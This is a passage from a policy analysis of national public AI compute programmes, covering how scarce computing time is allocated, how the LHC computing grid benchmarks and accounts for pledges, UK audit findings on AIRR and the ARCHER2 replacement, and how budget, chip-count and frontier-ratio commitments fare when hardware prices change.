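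Canada takes nearly the opposite position. The Alliance holds that the quality of research is not directly correlated with the amount of computing it uses, and that all applicants should share the effects of a shortage. It reduces requests according to their score and size instead of granting a few in full. NAIRR also leans towards wide access. Its pilot aimed to help researchers at smaller institutions who lack the hardware of large technology companies, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

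The best argument for concentrating computing time on fewer projects is that some work has a minimum size. A training run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A group that requests this much and receives 31% has to train a smaller model, which may not be enough to answer its research question. A group that planned 100 separate experiments can still run the 31 most useful ones. Cutting every request by a similar proportion therefore looks fair but harms some kinds of research much more than others.

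However, making large awards requires officials to know which projects deserve the time. The 8 million hours in the UK's open access call could support five projects at the maximum size, with a million hours left over, or 160 at the minimum. With only five projects, one bad choice would waste more than a sixth of the hours. UKRI's use of a lottery suggests that it doesn't fully trust reviewers to separate good proposals from slightly better ones, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of making a few large awards. Newcomers also need somewhere to learn, and one award of 1.4 million hours uses as much time as 140 Gateway awards.

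Neither government has shown that its approach produces better research. Canada states as a principle that quality doesn't depend on scale, and the roadmap's chapter on allocation has no data on the results of past awards.

The two systems also differ less than their principles suggest. AIRR gives newcomers priority in the Gateway lottery. In Canada, a group must need at least 25 RGU-years, or about two H100s for a year, before it can enter the competition. Canada also has large holders of computing time. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, lists 4,000 RGUs on the four newest Canadian machines in 2026, equivalent to about 330 H100s. That equals 29% of everything the Alliance awarded in 2025, although Mila's total may include time from outside the competition.

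A programme could settle much of this by asking applicants to state the smallest award that would still be useful. Projects with a high minimum would get their full request or nothing, and the rest could receive less than they asked for. EuroHPC comes close to this by setting a minimum and a maximum award for each machine. IT4Innovations lists 527,040 node-hours on JUPITER, the large German machine, with awards of between 25,000 and 220,000 node-hours. That is enough for at most 21 projects, and two awards of the maximum size would use more than 80% of the time.

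## How did particle physics keep shared computing pledges comparable?

For about twenty years, countries have pledged computing power to a shared pool for physicists who use the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The pool, the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), has around 1.3 million processor cores in 164 data centres (Szczepanek, Giordano and colleagues, *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite*, 2025).

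Each country buys its own machines, so the hardware differs from site to site. The members decided to compare contributions by the computing work each country's processors deliver rather than by cost. *HEPScore* (Giordano, Barbet and colleagues, 2023) explains that costs are hard to estimate because each country buys and runs computers in its own way.

### A yearly round of requests and pledges

ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, the four large experiments that use the grid, begin planning about a year and a half ahead. They submitted their first estimates for the year starting in April 2025 by 29 August 2023 (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2023, *Autumn 2023 Report of the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group*). The scrutiny group, a panel of experts from the funding countries and CERN, questions each experiment about its estimates and makes recommendations the following spring. Funding agencies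 then enter their pledges. Pledges for 2027 were due by 14 September 2026, according to WLCG.

The group asks detailed questions. In 2023 it asked ALICE how much spare capacity it had built into its request, and asked CMS to keep looking for the causes of its low processor efficiency. The group also recommends cuts, and in spring 2026 CMS and ALICE disputed cuts of roughly 10 petabytes, mostly of disk space, according to WLCG's April minutes. The review board, on which the funding agencies sit, then halved the increases in disk space for both experiments, according to WLCG's June minutes.

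The review board has less power over the countries than over the experiments. Under the founding agreement, which Bird (2017) quotes, it approves the experiments' requests but only takes note of the countries' pledges. The table compares the processing power that the scrutiny group recommended for 2023 with what countries pledged, in thousands of the grid's units.

| Experiment | Recommended | Pledged | Pledged as a share |
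|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3,917 | 4,101 | 105% |
| CMS | 2,870 | 2,949 | 103% |
| ALICE | 1,705 | 1,614 | 95% |
| LHCb | 1,363 | 1,297 | 95% |
| Total | 9,855 | 9,961 | 101% |

Countries pledged slightly more than enough in total, but they pledge to particular experiments, so a surplus at ATLAS doesn't help LHCb, which received only 91% of the disk space it needed. The shortfall did no harm in 2023, when LHCb was mostly testing its detector, but Allton and colleagues warned that LHCb's shortfalls kept recurring and could affect its later work.

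To measure delivery, WLCG multiplies the processor time that experiments use at a site by the site's average benchmark score. If half of a site's cores score 10 and half score 20, the average is 15, so a million core-hours of use counts as 15 million units. WLCG sends these totals to the funding agencies every month. Idle processors add nothing to them, whereas India's count of onboarded GPUs includes chips that nobody has rented.

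### How the old score drifted

From 2009 the grid's unit was HEP-SPEC06, a score obtained by running seven programs on a server. The programs were real applications, mostly scientific, but none came from particle physics. Physicists chose them because, on the machines of the time, a server's score closely predicted how fast it would run physics programs.

The benchmark stopped matching physics software as that software changed. Valassi, Alef and colleagues (2020), in *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting*, list several reasons. The benchmark used about 1 gigabyte of memory per core, but physics programs had come to need 2 or more. Its programs ran in an older 32-bit mode and on one core at a time, while physicists had moved to 64 bits and increasingly spread one program over several cores. On some systems, physics programs ran up to 20% faster or slower than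 the score predicted. The organisation that maintained the underlying benchmark retired it in 2018. The replacement ranked servers in nearly the same order, so it had the same fault.

Earlier units had also become outdated. In the 1980s CERN used a unit based on real physics programs, but by the early 1990s the original programs could no longer be run on new machines. A later unit was based on general-purpose programs. Around 2005 its scores began to diverge from machines' performance on physics programs, and HEP-SPEC06 replaced it. None of these units stayed accurate for much more than a decade.

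### Building HEPScore23

The new score, HEPScore23, is again based on real physics programs. CERN had dropped that approach partly because a modern physics program depends on so much other software and data that nobody could package it for other sites. Containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, have since solved that problem.

HEPScore23 has seven programs: two each from ATLAS and CMS, and one each from ALICE, LHCb and Belle II, an experiment in Japan. Its designers looked for programs that represented how the experiments used computing time and responded differently to different hardware. Each program runs three times, and the full set takes about three and a half hours on the reference machine, a server at CERN. Repeated tests on the same server agree to better than 1%. All seven programs count equally, so ATLAS and CMS each have twice the weight of any other experiment.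 Giordano and colleagues tried other weights and found they made little difference.

The designers then scaled the new score so that the reference machine kept its old score. A server that processes physics events 1.5 times as fast as that machine therefore scores 1.5 times as much. The two scores match exactly only on the reference machine. Newer servers tend to score higher on HEPScore23 than on the old benchmark, and older ones tend to score lower. For processors from 2012, the new score is about 0.7 times the old one.

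WLCG let sites keep the old scores for existing hardware. Retesting everything would have cut the official capacity of a site full of 2012 processors by 30%, even though its machines were the same. According to HEPiX (2023), a forum of physics computing centres, only machines bought after April 2023 needed the new score. The scrutiny group treated the old and new units as roughly equal and expected to keep monitoring whether that held.

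The switch caused little disruption, but it left many outdated scores in the accounts. Szczepanek and colleagues ran the new benchmark more than 187,000 times on machines doing normal work for ATLAS. They had enough data to check 72 sites, and at 32% of these, some declared scores were off by more than 25%. Old declarations were the main cause. Administrators had set up 80% of the job queues by copying existing ones, and 50% of the queues had inherited the original's score even if their hardware was newer. One queue of Arm processors was nearly twice as fast as its declared score.

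The errors largely cancelled out. Across all the sites, measured speed was 6% higher than declared speed, so ATLAS was getting slightly more computing than the accounts showed. The errors matter more when WLCG compares one country with another. Checking the declared scores used only 0.06% of the machines' working time.

### The flat-budget rule

A common unit doesn't determine how much a country should pledge, so the physicists also plan on a flat budget, in which each country's spending stays the same from year to year and capacity grows only because the money buys more. *HEP computing collaborations for the challenges of the next decade* (2022) reports that funding agencies made clear during the LHC's 2015–2018 run that they would not exceed this budget.

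The rule depends on an estimate of how much more the same money will buy each year. The table's assumptions for 2017 and 2018 come from *A Roadmap for HEP Software and Computing R&D for the 2020s* (2017) and Meinhard's *LHC Computing Challenges* (2018). The figures based on CERN's experience come from Panzer-Steindel's *Computing Technology and Market Evolution with a view on Run 4 (HL-LHC)* (2024), and the latest assumption comes from Letts and Di Girolamo (2025).

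| | Processing power per year | Disk space per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in 2017 | +15% | +25% |
| Assumed in 2018 | +15% | +20% |
| CERN's average over the five years to 2024 | About +20% | About +20% |
| Assumed from 2025 | +10%, give or take 5 points | +5%, give or take 5 points |

The assumption for processors was cautious at first. An improvement of 20% a year gives about 2.5 times the capacity for the same money after five years, compared with 2 times at 15%. But progress had slowed by 2024, and disk space had become more expensive over the previous two years. Panzer-Steindel still assumed 20% for future purchases, and calculated that a rate of 10% would change the result for 2029 by a factor of 1.8.

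Small differences in wording matter too. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for Europe's particle physics strategy, describes a 20% yearly fall in costs and says that a flat budget would then buy about six times as much after ten years. That figure is correct if the budget buys 20% more each year. If costs fell 20% a year, the budget would buy 25% more each year, or about nine times as much after ten years.

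The experiments seem to plan around the rule. Their combined requests for processing power in 2025 were 31% above what the scrutiny group had recommended for 2023, a rise of about 14% a year. The rule has also pushed them to improve their software. In 2017 planners thought that the upgraded LHC, now due to start in 2030, would need almost ten times as much computing as better hardware alone could provide. By 2024 the most optimistic plans fitted a flat budget if prices fell 15% a year, according to *Hardware Technology Trends in HEP Computing* (Sciabà, 2024).

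Then the AI boom pushed up the price of memory. *Sustainable Computing in an Era of Rising Hardware Costs*, by Atzori, Fisk and Girone, reports that the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, placed a $6.5 million order in September 2025. The manufacturer cancelled it because it would have lost too much money, then quoted $13 million in February and $19 million three weeks later. That is one buyer's experience, but Atzori and colleagues estimate that ordinary physics servers doubled in price within six months. *Retour HEPiX printemps @Lisbonne* (2026), workshop notes by the French physics computing centre CC-IN2P3, repeats a speaker's warning of an "existential threat for WLCG flat budget". The speaker was more worried about storage than processors, because most sites had bought their processors the year before.

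Suppose a site spends the same amount every year, keeps its machines for five years, and normally gets 10% more capacity for its money each year. If prices double and then resume their old trend, its total capacity falls by about 3% in the first year instead of growing by 10%. After five years it is 19% lower than at the start instead of 61% higher. But if the site keeps its oldest machines for one extra year, capacity rises by 13% in the first year.

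Keeping old machines longer is therefore a good short-term response, and the pledge system allows it because countries promise capacity rather than new hardware. Atzori and colleagues suggest running ordinary servers for eight to ten years instead of five or six. This costs more in electricity and repairs, and if prices stay high, it can only delay the loss.

### Waiting for a GPU unit

The grid doesn't yet have a way to count GPUs in its pledges. In April 2026, no experiment was ready to formally request or accept GPUs, according to Smirnova, Di Girolamo and Letts (2026) in *WLCG Workshop on Heterogeneous Architectures*. Some experiments already use them heavily. ALICE, for example, does 50% to 60% of its full offline processing on GPUs.

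GPUs are hard to score partly because their value depends on the software. A physics program that can't use a GPU gets nothing from it, and a program that physicists have only partly adapted may run much faster on the same chip a year later. A fixed score would then be wrong even though the hardware hadn't changed.

It is easier to score chips on a single program. Bouvet and Duflot (2026), in *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR*, report that for the software CMS uses to select collisions, one Nvidia T4 is worth about 1,400 HEPScore23 units and the newer L4 about 3,200. The L4 is thus 2.3 times as useful for this job, although Nvidia rates it at 3.7 times the T4's speed in 32-bit arithmetic. A unit based on rated speed, such as Canada's, could overvalue the newer chip for this work.

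HEPiX is developing a GPU version of the score, and by April 2026 it had chosen eight real physics programs for it. To request GPUs for 2030, the experiments need the GPU benchmark, the accounting and their own software ready before the summer of 2028. In June 2026 WLCG appointed Stefano Piano, a former computing coordinator, to lead its discussions on GPUs.

Rising server prices have made this more urgent. Atzori and colleagues report that the price of an ordinary server nearly tripled in a year, from $32,000 to $95,000, while the price of one with eight GPUs rose 40%, from $250,000 to $350,000. They used to think a program had to run 10 to 20 times faster on a GPU server to justify the cost, but now think 3 to 5 times is enough.

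### What AI programmes could copy

The accounting would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to physics. An AI programme could multiply each machine's hours of use by a score for that machine and publish the result beside the pledge. But the AI programmes that veda.ng compared don't publish comparable usage figures.

The planning is harder for AIRR to copy because physicists can predict much of their work. They know roughly how long the accelerator will run each year and how much computing each collision needs, so a scrutiny group can check a request by arithmetic. Even so, LHCb asked for 60% more in 2025 than in 2024. AIRR has hundreds of projects rather than four experiments, and many project teams can't say what they will be running in 18 months.

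A benchmark of real AI programs, like the library the UK government plans, would probably also need revising more often than HEPScore23. HEPScore23's designers wanted programs that would stay representative for at least two or three years, which is a long time in AI. A national compute programme could still scale each new version of its benchmark to the old one on a reference machine, provided it occasionally retested older hardware.

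The biggest difference from AI training is that physicists can process each collision separately, so cores in 164 data centres can share the work and it makes sense to add up their scores. Large AI training jobs need closely linked chips, and a score for individual servers doesn't measure those links. If AI pledges used such a score, a country could double its pledge by adding small clusters, and its researchers still couldn't train a larger model.

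## Who reviews these programmes, and what have the reviews found?

Consultants, auditors, parliamentary committees and funders all review shared compute programmes, but they have different powers.

| Review | Who carries it out | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Usually consultants hired by the department | How officials run the programme, and the case for more money |
| State audit | Auditors independent of the government | Nothing directly; auditors publish findings and recommendations |
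| Parliamentary inquiry | Elected members, who question officials | Nothing directly, but the government has to reply |
| Renewal decision | The funder | Whether the programme continues, and at what size |
| Technical review | The funder, with researchers | The target or unit itself |

A funder can end a project even after spending most of the money. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) describes a research aircraft on which UKRI had spent £46 million of a £49 million upgrade budget. In February 2026, UKRI decided to stop funding it. The aircraft was becoming more expensive to run, and the upgrade was late and would have delivered less than planned. Funders face a similar decision about supercomputers, which need replacing about every five years.

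The National Audit Office checks whether British departments get value for money. It has no legal power to question the merits of policy objectives, so it could criticise how officials carry out AIRR's twentyfold expansion but not the aim of having more public computing.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, takes up many of the auditors' reports and questions the officials responsible. The process is slow. The committee opened an inquiry into UKRI in March 2025, reported in July and received the government's reply in October, according to UK Parliament's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025). At recent growth rates, the world's largest AI data centre doubles in size in about the time between the inquiry's opening and the government's reply. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* tracks the committee's unfinished recommendations, some of which date from the 2017–19 parliamentary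 session.

### AIRR's first evaluation

In November 2026 the UK government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. A baseline evaluation records how a programme starts so that later evaluations can measure change. This one covers the set-up and early operation of Dawn and Isambard-AI and includes a survey of users.

Salmon reports that London Economics called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years that government infrastructure usually takes. The vast majority of surveyed users said AIRR's benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. London Economics also found that the people running the machines had gained skills, and that universities and companies were finding it easier to work together.

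Most users get their computing time free, so the benefits can easily outweigh the effort of applying. The answers don't show whether AIRR was worth its public cost. A survey of users also leaves out researchers whose applications failed. The two-fifths figure is more informative, but it could include anything from a new drug to a minor software tool, and some of those users might have done the same work on rented chips.

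A later evaluation could compare projects that won computing time with similar projects that didn't. The partial lottery in UKRI's open access call already makes this possible. If UKRI followed the winners and losers for a few years, any large difference in their results would probably be due to the computing time.

London Economics counted 414 university projects. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users on Isambard-AI alone after a year. The two counts probably cover different periods, and Bristol's may include companies and public bodies. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, so 1,000 projects could have averaged no more than 48,000 GPU-hours each, or five to six GPUs running all year.

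Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said use had exceeded the centre's expectations. London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied, but that demand was already starting to look "constrained by system capacity". It pointed in particular to the computing time now going to start-ups through Sovereign AI.

This will make future evaluations harder. Hours of use are a fair measure of demand while a machine has spare capacity. Once it is full, they mostly reflect its size, so evaluators have to look at rejected applications and waiting times instead.

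### Six pounds for every pound

The government also published a companion report on the economic returns from its AI computing investments. According to Salmon, the central estimate is a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending. If that ratio held for all of the £2 billion the UK has committed to public computing by 2030, the return would be £12 billion.

This estimate must depend largely on forecasts, because AIRR's two machines have both been in full operation only since mid-2025, and research usually takes years to produce anything people can sell. It also covers the UK's AI computing investments as a group, so the return on AIRR alone could be much higher or lower.

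Any such estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the public money. If half of the benefits came from projects that would have gone ahead on rented chips, each £1 spent would have produced only £3 of new benefits, plus whatever those users saved by not renting.

Hardware prices also affect the ratio. If the same computing capacity cost 50% more, the return would fall from £6 to £4 even though researchers did the same work. Lower prices would make the programme look better without any change in the research.

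The ratio is also an average, so it is weak evidence of the value of expanding AIRR. McIntosh-Smith described demand for Isambard-AI as "pent up", which suggests some of the first projects had been waiting for a machine and may have been unusually valuable. The last part of a twentyfold expansion could return much less per pound.

Benefit-cost ratios may have little influence on which machines UKRI buys. The National Audit Office found that UKRI's decision-makers concentrate on scientific merit rather than these ratios when choosing research infrastructure, because the benefits of a single proposal are hard to predict and even harder to value in money. The economic cases the auditors read had taken considerable time to produce but didn't clearly explain how uncertain the benefits were. The £6 figure is probably more useful to ministers asking the Treasury for money than to UKRI when it chooses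 machines.

### The late replacement of ARCHER2

The auditors' case study on computing covered ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, and its planned replacement. They concluded that DSIT and UKRI had been too slow. London Economics praised AIRR, but it judged how quickly officials set up machines that ministers had already agreed to fund. The auditors also judged the years it took to reach a decision.

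ARCHER2 was the 22nd fastest computer in the world when it opened in 2021, and had fallen to 88th by the time of the audit. It opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed more testing than expected. On the original schedule it would have ranked 13th.

In 2021, UKRI believed that some scientific questions needed a machine about 50 times as fast. Officials commissioned a business case for one but didn't approve it. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 recommended that the government publish a plan for replacing its existing systems, and the 2023 review also recommended that it start building the faster machine immediately. The government didn't publish a replacement plan until July 2025, after it had cancelled the first Edinburgh project.

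MPs asked about this delay at a Public Accounts Committee hearing on 11 June, recorded in *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026). Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, replied that UKRI had identified the need in good time and written a business case, but there hadn't been enough money. The lack of money explains why the UK didn't have the machine, but it is a weaker excuse for taking four years to publish a plan, which costs very little by comparison.

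ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before operators switch on its successor. Researchers should get access in early 2028, so they would face a gap of 14 to 16 months. Chapman told the committee that there should be no gap for users, because UKRI had paid for several smaller systems to use in the meantime. One of them, Mary Coombs at the Daresbury laboratory in north-west England, runs at 24.4 petaFLOP/s, compared with ARCHER2's 19.5.

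The replacement systems may well be fast enough in total, but some groups' software may run poorly on a different machine, and the largest jobs may be too big for any one system. Operators could show whether these problems have occurred by publishing how many former ARCHER2 projects have moved and how long their jobs took.

### What the new machine will cost and how fast it will be

The National Audit Office says the £750 million for the new Edinburgh machine includes contingency and five years of operation. It expects the machine to cost around ten times as much as ARCHER2 to build and maintain. If the machine is 50 times as fast, a pound will buy about five times as much speed. That is an improvement of roughly 30% a year between the two opening dates, well below the 45% a year for AI chips up to 2025. The new machine could use up to eight times as much electricity, in which case speed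 per watt would improve by about 34% a year, in line with the trend for leading AI supercomputers.

However, the auditors expect the new system to reach 10^18 operations per second only "in the best-case scenario", whereas EPCC, which will host it, describes that speed as a minimum. The hardware budget for the second Edinburgh project was 18% lower than for the first, before tax, but the saving per unit of speed disappears if the machine reaches only 82% of its planned speed.

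Chapman wouldn't tell the committee how fast the machine would be. "We have a budget," he said, and the speed would depend on the purchase. He did say that it would be in the world's top 50, but this is a very cautious promise. Isambard-AI ranked 15th in November 2026 with about a fifth of the speed planned for Edinburgh, so the new machine could fall far short of its planned speed and still be in the top 50.

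Electricity supply also limited the schedule, because a new grid connection can take several years. The auditors found that operators can switch the machine on in 2027 only because the University of Edinburgh had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection.

### Budgets that officials fixed too early

The auditors' findings on other research projects also matter for computing. They found that UKRI had fixed some budgets before anyone could have understood the costs. For the John Innes Centre, a plant and microbe research institute, UKRI set the maximum budget in 2020 and approved the project in 2022, before the design was ready. Costs then rose, so UKRI now expects to pay £368 million instead of £318 million, and the centre still had to reduce the project's scope.

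Optimism was part of the problem. UKRI's research councils wanted their own projects to win funding, which gave them little reason to dwell on the risks. The business case for the aircraft upgrade rated the project "very low risk" before engineers had done detailed feasibility studies. A supercomputer's sponsors have the same incentive, and the price of its main component can change a lot between approval and purchase.

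Chapman told the Public Accounts Committee that independent advisers examine each proposal and that budgets include a reserve for unexpected costs. He said UKRI also increasingly releases a small amount of money first to work out the full cost, then decides whether to continue. He accepted that some of this early money would produce nothing if UKRI stopped the project. For a supercomputer, the delay is also a drawback because the machine will be out of date sooner relative to others.

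Annual budgets can also lead to underspending. UKRI expected to overspend in 2023, so for almost two years it stopped infrastructure projects from bringing spending forward. Other projects were running late, and the fund as a whole spent £81 million (18%) less than planned over two years. UKRI still promised each project its full budget but didn't add the unspent money to later years' budgets, which left less for new projects.

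DSIT has since agreed with the Treasury that it can move 1.5% of its total spending between years. If this applies to its research budget of about £13.9 billion, the allowance is about £209 million. AIRR alone is due to spend over £300 million in 2029, so if that payment slipped by a year, the allowance wouldn't cover it. DSIT might then have to find savings elsewhere or ask the Treasury for an exception.

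The committee also asked why so few research bodies have ten-year budgets. Emran Mian, DSIT's top official, said too many ten-year budgets would make it harder to respond to new science. Chapman said some freedom to move money between years was more useful. He quoted a counterpart abroad who considers seven-year budgets both the best and the worst thing about science in their country.

DSIT has also tried to speed up decisions. The main text of a business case, which often ran to 400 pages in total, should now be no more than 12 pages, and UKRI can approve projects of up to £100 million without going to the department. The main AIRR and Edinburgh purchases are well above that limit. Shorter documents should help if they make the main risks easier to see, but they wouldn't have corrected the aircraft's risk rating.

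Computing is now taking a larger share of infrastructure money. UKRI's digital infrastructure budget was £48 million in 2024–25, about 4% of its infrastructure spending, although some computing may have come under other headings. Chapman told MPs that digital projects would receive over £2 billion of more than £5.5 billion in future commitments. Meanwhile, UKRI cut its plans for the fund that pays for other large facilities, and in December 2025 it dropped four projects it had already announced. No reviewer appears to have compared the value of more computing with that of those projects.

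### Measuring a machine with two purposes

Mian told the committee that DSIT would once have bought the chips that seemed fastest. DSIT now wants AIRR's new system to take several kinds of chip, partly so that British companies can win their first large customer. The committee's chair welcomed this.

The change makes the programme harder to evaluate. A machine with British chips might give researchers less computing per pound than one with only Nvidia chips, but still be a success if the British chip companies grow. Managers might also use industrial policy to defend a machine that is simply poor for research. Evaluators will need to report the research and industrial results separately, and the government could help by stating in advance how much computing it is willing to give up to support the companies.

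UKRI doesn't yet monitor its infrastructure consistently. DSIT told the auditors that this makes it harder to understand the whole range of facilities and report on their effects. Chapman accepted the criticism. He said UKRI was preparing about 50 measures for its first-year delivery plan, and that the department would use around ten of them to hold him to account. Measures that work for every facility, such as publications and jobs, are unlikely to show whether a supercomputer's users got the hours they needed.

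### A corrected emissions estimate

Officials sometimes revise a planning figure without waiting for an audit. DSIT (2025) published an evidence annex with its Compute Roadmap in July 2025, then corrected it in April 2026 and greatly raised its estimate of emissions.

Estimates of data centre emissions depend on how much electricity the centres use and how much carbon dioxide each unit of electricity produces. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that produces about 0.9 million tonnes. If the electricity comes from gas, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, it produces 3.5 million tonnes. The 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres that the government expects to need by 2030 would therefore emit 5 to 21 million tonnes a year, not counting cooling.

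AIRR would cause very little of this. Its new supercomputer should use up to 30 megawatts, or 0.5% of the 6 gigawatts. A higher emissions figure is therefore a reason to reconsider the plans for private data centres and their power supply, but it doesn't change how much computing researchers need.

### ARIA reconsiders its target

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds high-risk research, has a programme that aims to cut the cost of training AI 1,000-fold. In February 2025 ARIA reviewed whether to replace this cost target with a measure of hardware performance. The researchers it funds preferred to keep the cost target, and ARIA paid for quarterly benchmarking to track progress.

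A cost target has the advantage of counting everything a user pays for. A new chip might do ten times as much arithmetic for the same electricity but also cost ten times as much. It would do very well on a measure of energy efficiency but do little to make training cheaper.

But costs also change for reasons unrelated to the research. The price of renting H100s on one-year contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so the same training job on the same chips cost more.

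Better algorithms cause a larger distortion than better chips. If algorithms keep making AI about six times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given result will fall 1,000-fold in less than four years without any new hardware. Chips alone, improving at 45% a year, would take nearly 19 years to produce the same fall.

ARIA can deal with both problems by testing new hardware on a fixed set of training jobs and comparing it with the best commercial chips at the time. It would have to calculate costs using prices from a stated date. Quarterly tests should show when commercial progress has made part of the target easier. This seems better than switching to a hardware measure, as long as ARIA updates the jobs when AI developers change how they train models.

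### The United States, the EU and India

When NAIRR moved from a pilot to a permanent operations centre, the main public evidence from the pilot was the number of projects it had supported and the estimated value of companies' donations. These figures show that researchers wanted the service and companies were willing to contribute, but they are much less useful for judging what the research achieved or what the same service would cost without the donations.

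The European Court of Auditors checks EuroHPC's accounts every year, which can show whether EuroHPC recorded and spent its money properly. But deciding whether a gigafactory needs 100,000 H100-equivalents requires a review of users' needs, which is closer to what interface, a think tank, has asked for.

Some of the most useful figures on India's programme come from ministers' answers to questions in parliament. The answers gave the number of GPUs companies had installed by early 2025, the money the IndiaAI Mission had received by February 2026 and the GPU-hours granted by that August. IndiaAI's letter to its providers about unused GPUs may have had more effect than the questions, since officials later said they would let providers sell unused GPU time abroad.

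Parliamentary questions produce only the information that members ask for. In the UK, Narayan answered a question about AIRR's capacity by listing its chips, but did not say how much researchers had used them.

### Which programmes publish the hours used?

veda.ng found no comparable figures for the first four programmes in the table. Canada and the physics grid are more open about other parts of the process.

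| Programme | Main figures it reports | Hours used |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR (UK) | Chips, projects, hours offered in some calls | No comparable figure |
| NAIRR (US) | Projects, value of donations | No comparable figure |
| EuroHPC (EU) | Hours offered in each call | No comparable figure |
| IndiaAI Mission | Chips onboarded, hours granted, subsidies | No comparable figure |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Capacity, requests and awards | Mainly reports awards |
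| Physics grid (WLCG) | Pledges and use, by site | Monthly totals, adjusted for processor speed |

The missing figures limit what reviewers can conclude. If AIRR's costs rose by 20%, an evaluator couldn't tell from a count of projects whether each hour of research had become more expensive or researchers had used more hours.

AIRR could probably publish this figure without much extra work. UKRI lets groups ask for more time only after they have used over 90% of their award, so operators must already record how many hours each project uses.

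## Which kinds of commitment hold up best when prices change?

Suppose a country has 10,000 AI chips that cost £40,000 each, or £400 million in total. After five years they need replacing, and the cost of replacing them depends on what the government promised. If chip speed improves by 30% a year, a new chip will be 3.7 times as fast. Suppose it costs either the same as before or twice as much. A doubling is plausible because each new generation has cost more than the last.

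| Promise | Cost if chip prices stay the same | Cost if chip prices double | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of chips | £400m | £800m | 3.7× |
| Same speed | £108m | £216m | 1× |
| Same budget | £400m | £400m | 3.7× or 1.9× |
| Budget indexed to the price of a chip | £400m | £800m | 3.7× |
| Same ratio to a frontier that grows a hundredfold | £10.8bn | £21.6bn | 100× |
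| Same share of requests met, with 14 times the demand | £1.5bn | £3.1bn | 14× |
| Rolling refresh at £80m a year | £400m | £400m | 2.4× or 1.5× |

Keeping the original speed takes about 2,700 new chips, while matching a hundredfold rise at the frontier takes about 270,000. The row on requests is based on demand growing 1.7-fold a year, as in DSIT's high-demand scenario for the public sector. In the last row, the government replaces a fifth of its chips every year, and any rise in price is gradual. All the figures cover chips alone, and a complete machine costs roughly twice as much as its chips.

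The choice of commitment affects the total cost far more than the price of chips does. Doubling the chip price at most doubles the total cost, but at either price, keeping up with the frontier costs a hundred times as much as maintaining the original speed.

The promises also differ in who pays when prices rise and how easily officials can meet them on paper.

| Promise | Who bears the price risk | How officials could game it | Could a finance ministry accept it? |
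|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Taxpayers | Buy the cheapest chips that count | Yes, with a limit on cost |
| Speed | Taxpayers, though the cost usually falls | Quote the speed at a lower precision | Yes, if the target is fixed |
| Budget | Researchers | Count buildings, or money already announced | Yes, easily |
| Indexed budget | Taxpayers | Choose a favourable index | Only with a cap |
| Frontier ratio | Taxpayers, who also pay for other people's growth | Redefine the frontier | Almost certainly not |
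| Service standard | Taxpayers if the government honours it, otherwise researchers | Turn more requests away | As a target, or as a guarantee for small awards |
| Rolling refresh | Researchers, if the yearly sum is fixed | Skip a year | Yes, though it ties future ministers |

### Indexing a budget to hardware prices

An indexed budget rises and falls with a published price, as some pensions do with inflation. The difficulty is choosing the price, and a science ministry that asks for indexing to protect its researchers could end up with a budget cut. If chips double in price but each does 3.7 times as much computing, a £400 million budget that follows the price of a chip rises to £800 million, while one that follows the price of computing speed falls to £216 million.

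Price series for the same chip can diverge, as they did for H100 rents in the winter of 2025–26. A £100 million rental budget would have risen to £138 million if tied to one-year contract prices, but fallen to £99 million if tied to SemiAnalysis' composite index. The cost target in ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024) depends on market prices in the same way.

Indexing also weakens the buyer's position. When one company sells most of the chips, its prices largely determine the index, so it knows that public budgets will rise if it charges more. A single country's programme is probably too small to affect Nvidia's pricing, but the problem would grow if many governments indexed their budgets.

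A finance ministry might agree to share the risk of rising chip prices. If it covered half of any increase, a doubling in price would raise the budget from £400 million to £600 million. That would buy 7,500 chips with a combined 2.8 times the original speed, compared with 1.9 times under a fixed budget. No national programme appears to index its compute budget in this way, so the rule seems untested in practice.

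### Tying the programme to the frontier

The cost of keeping a set ratio to the frontier depends on which machines count as the frontier. If chip prices stay the same, the example country would have to spend about £2.7 billion after five years to match the growth of leading public systems (1.9-fold a year). Matching the growth of the largest private data centre (3.3-fold a year) would cost about £42 billion, so officials could save tens of billions by changing the definition.

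The bigger problem is that a few companies' investment would determine how much the government spends. If they doubled their investment, public spending would double too, whether or not researchers needed more computing. If investment collapsed, the ratio would require the government to buy less just when chips were probably cheap.

The ratio is still worth publishing every year because it shows which kinds of research are moving out of reach. A large fall could trigger a review instead of automatic spending. Reviewers could ask, for example, whether safety researchers still had a machine large enough to study how big models behave during training.

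### Promising a service

A service standard is a promise about what users experience, such as a decision within a month or computing time for 60% of sound requests. This kind of commitment is the closest to what researchers care about. Salmon reports that London Economics compared AIRR's capacity with demand, which amounts to an informal test of service.

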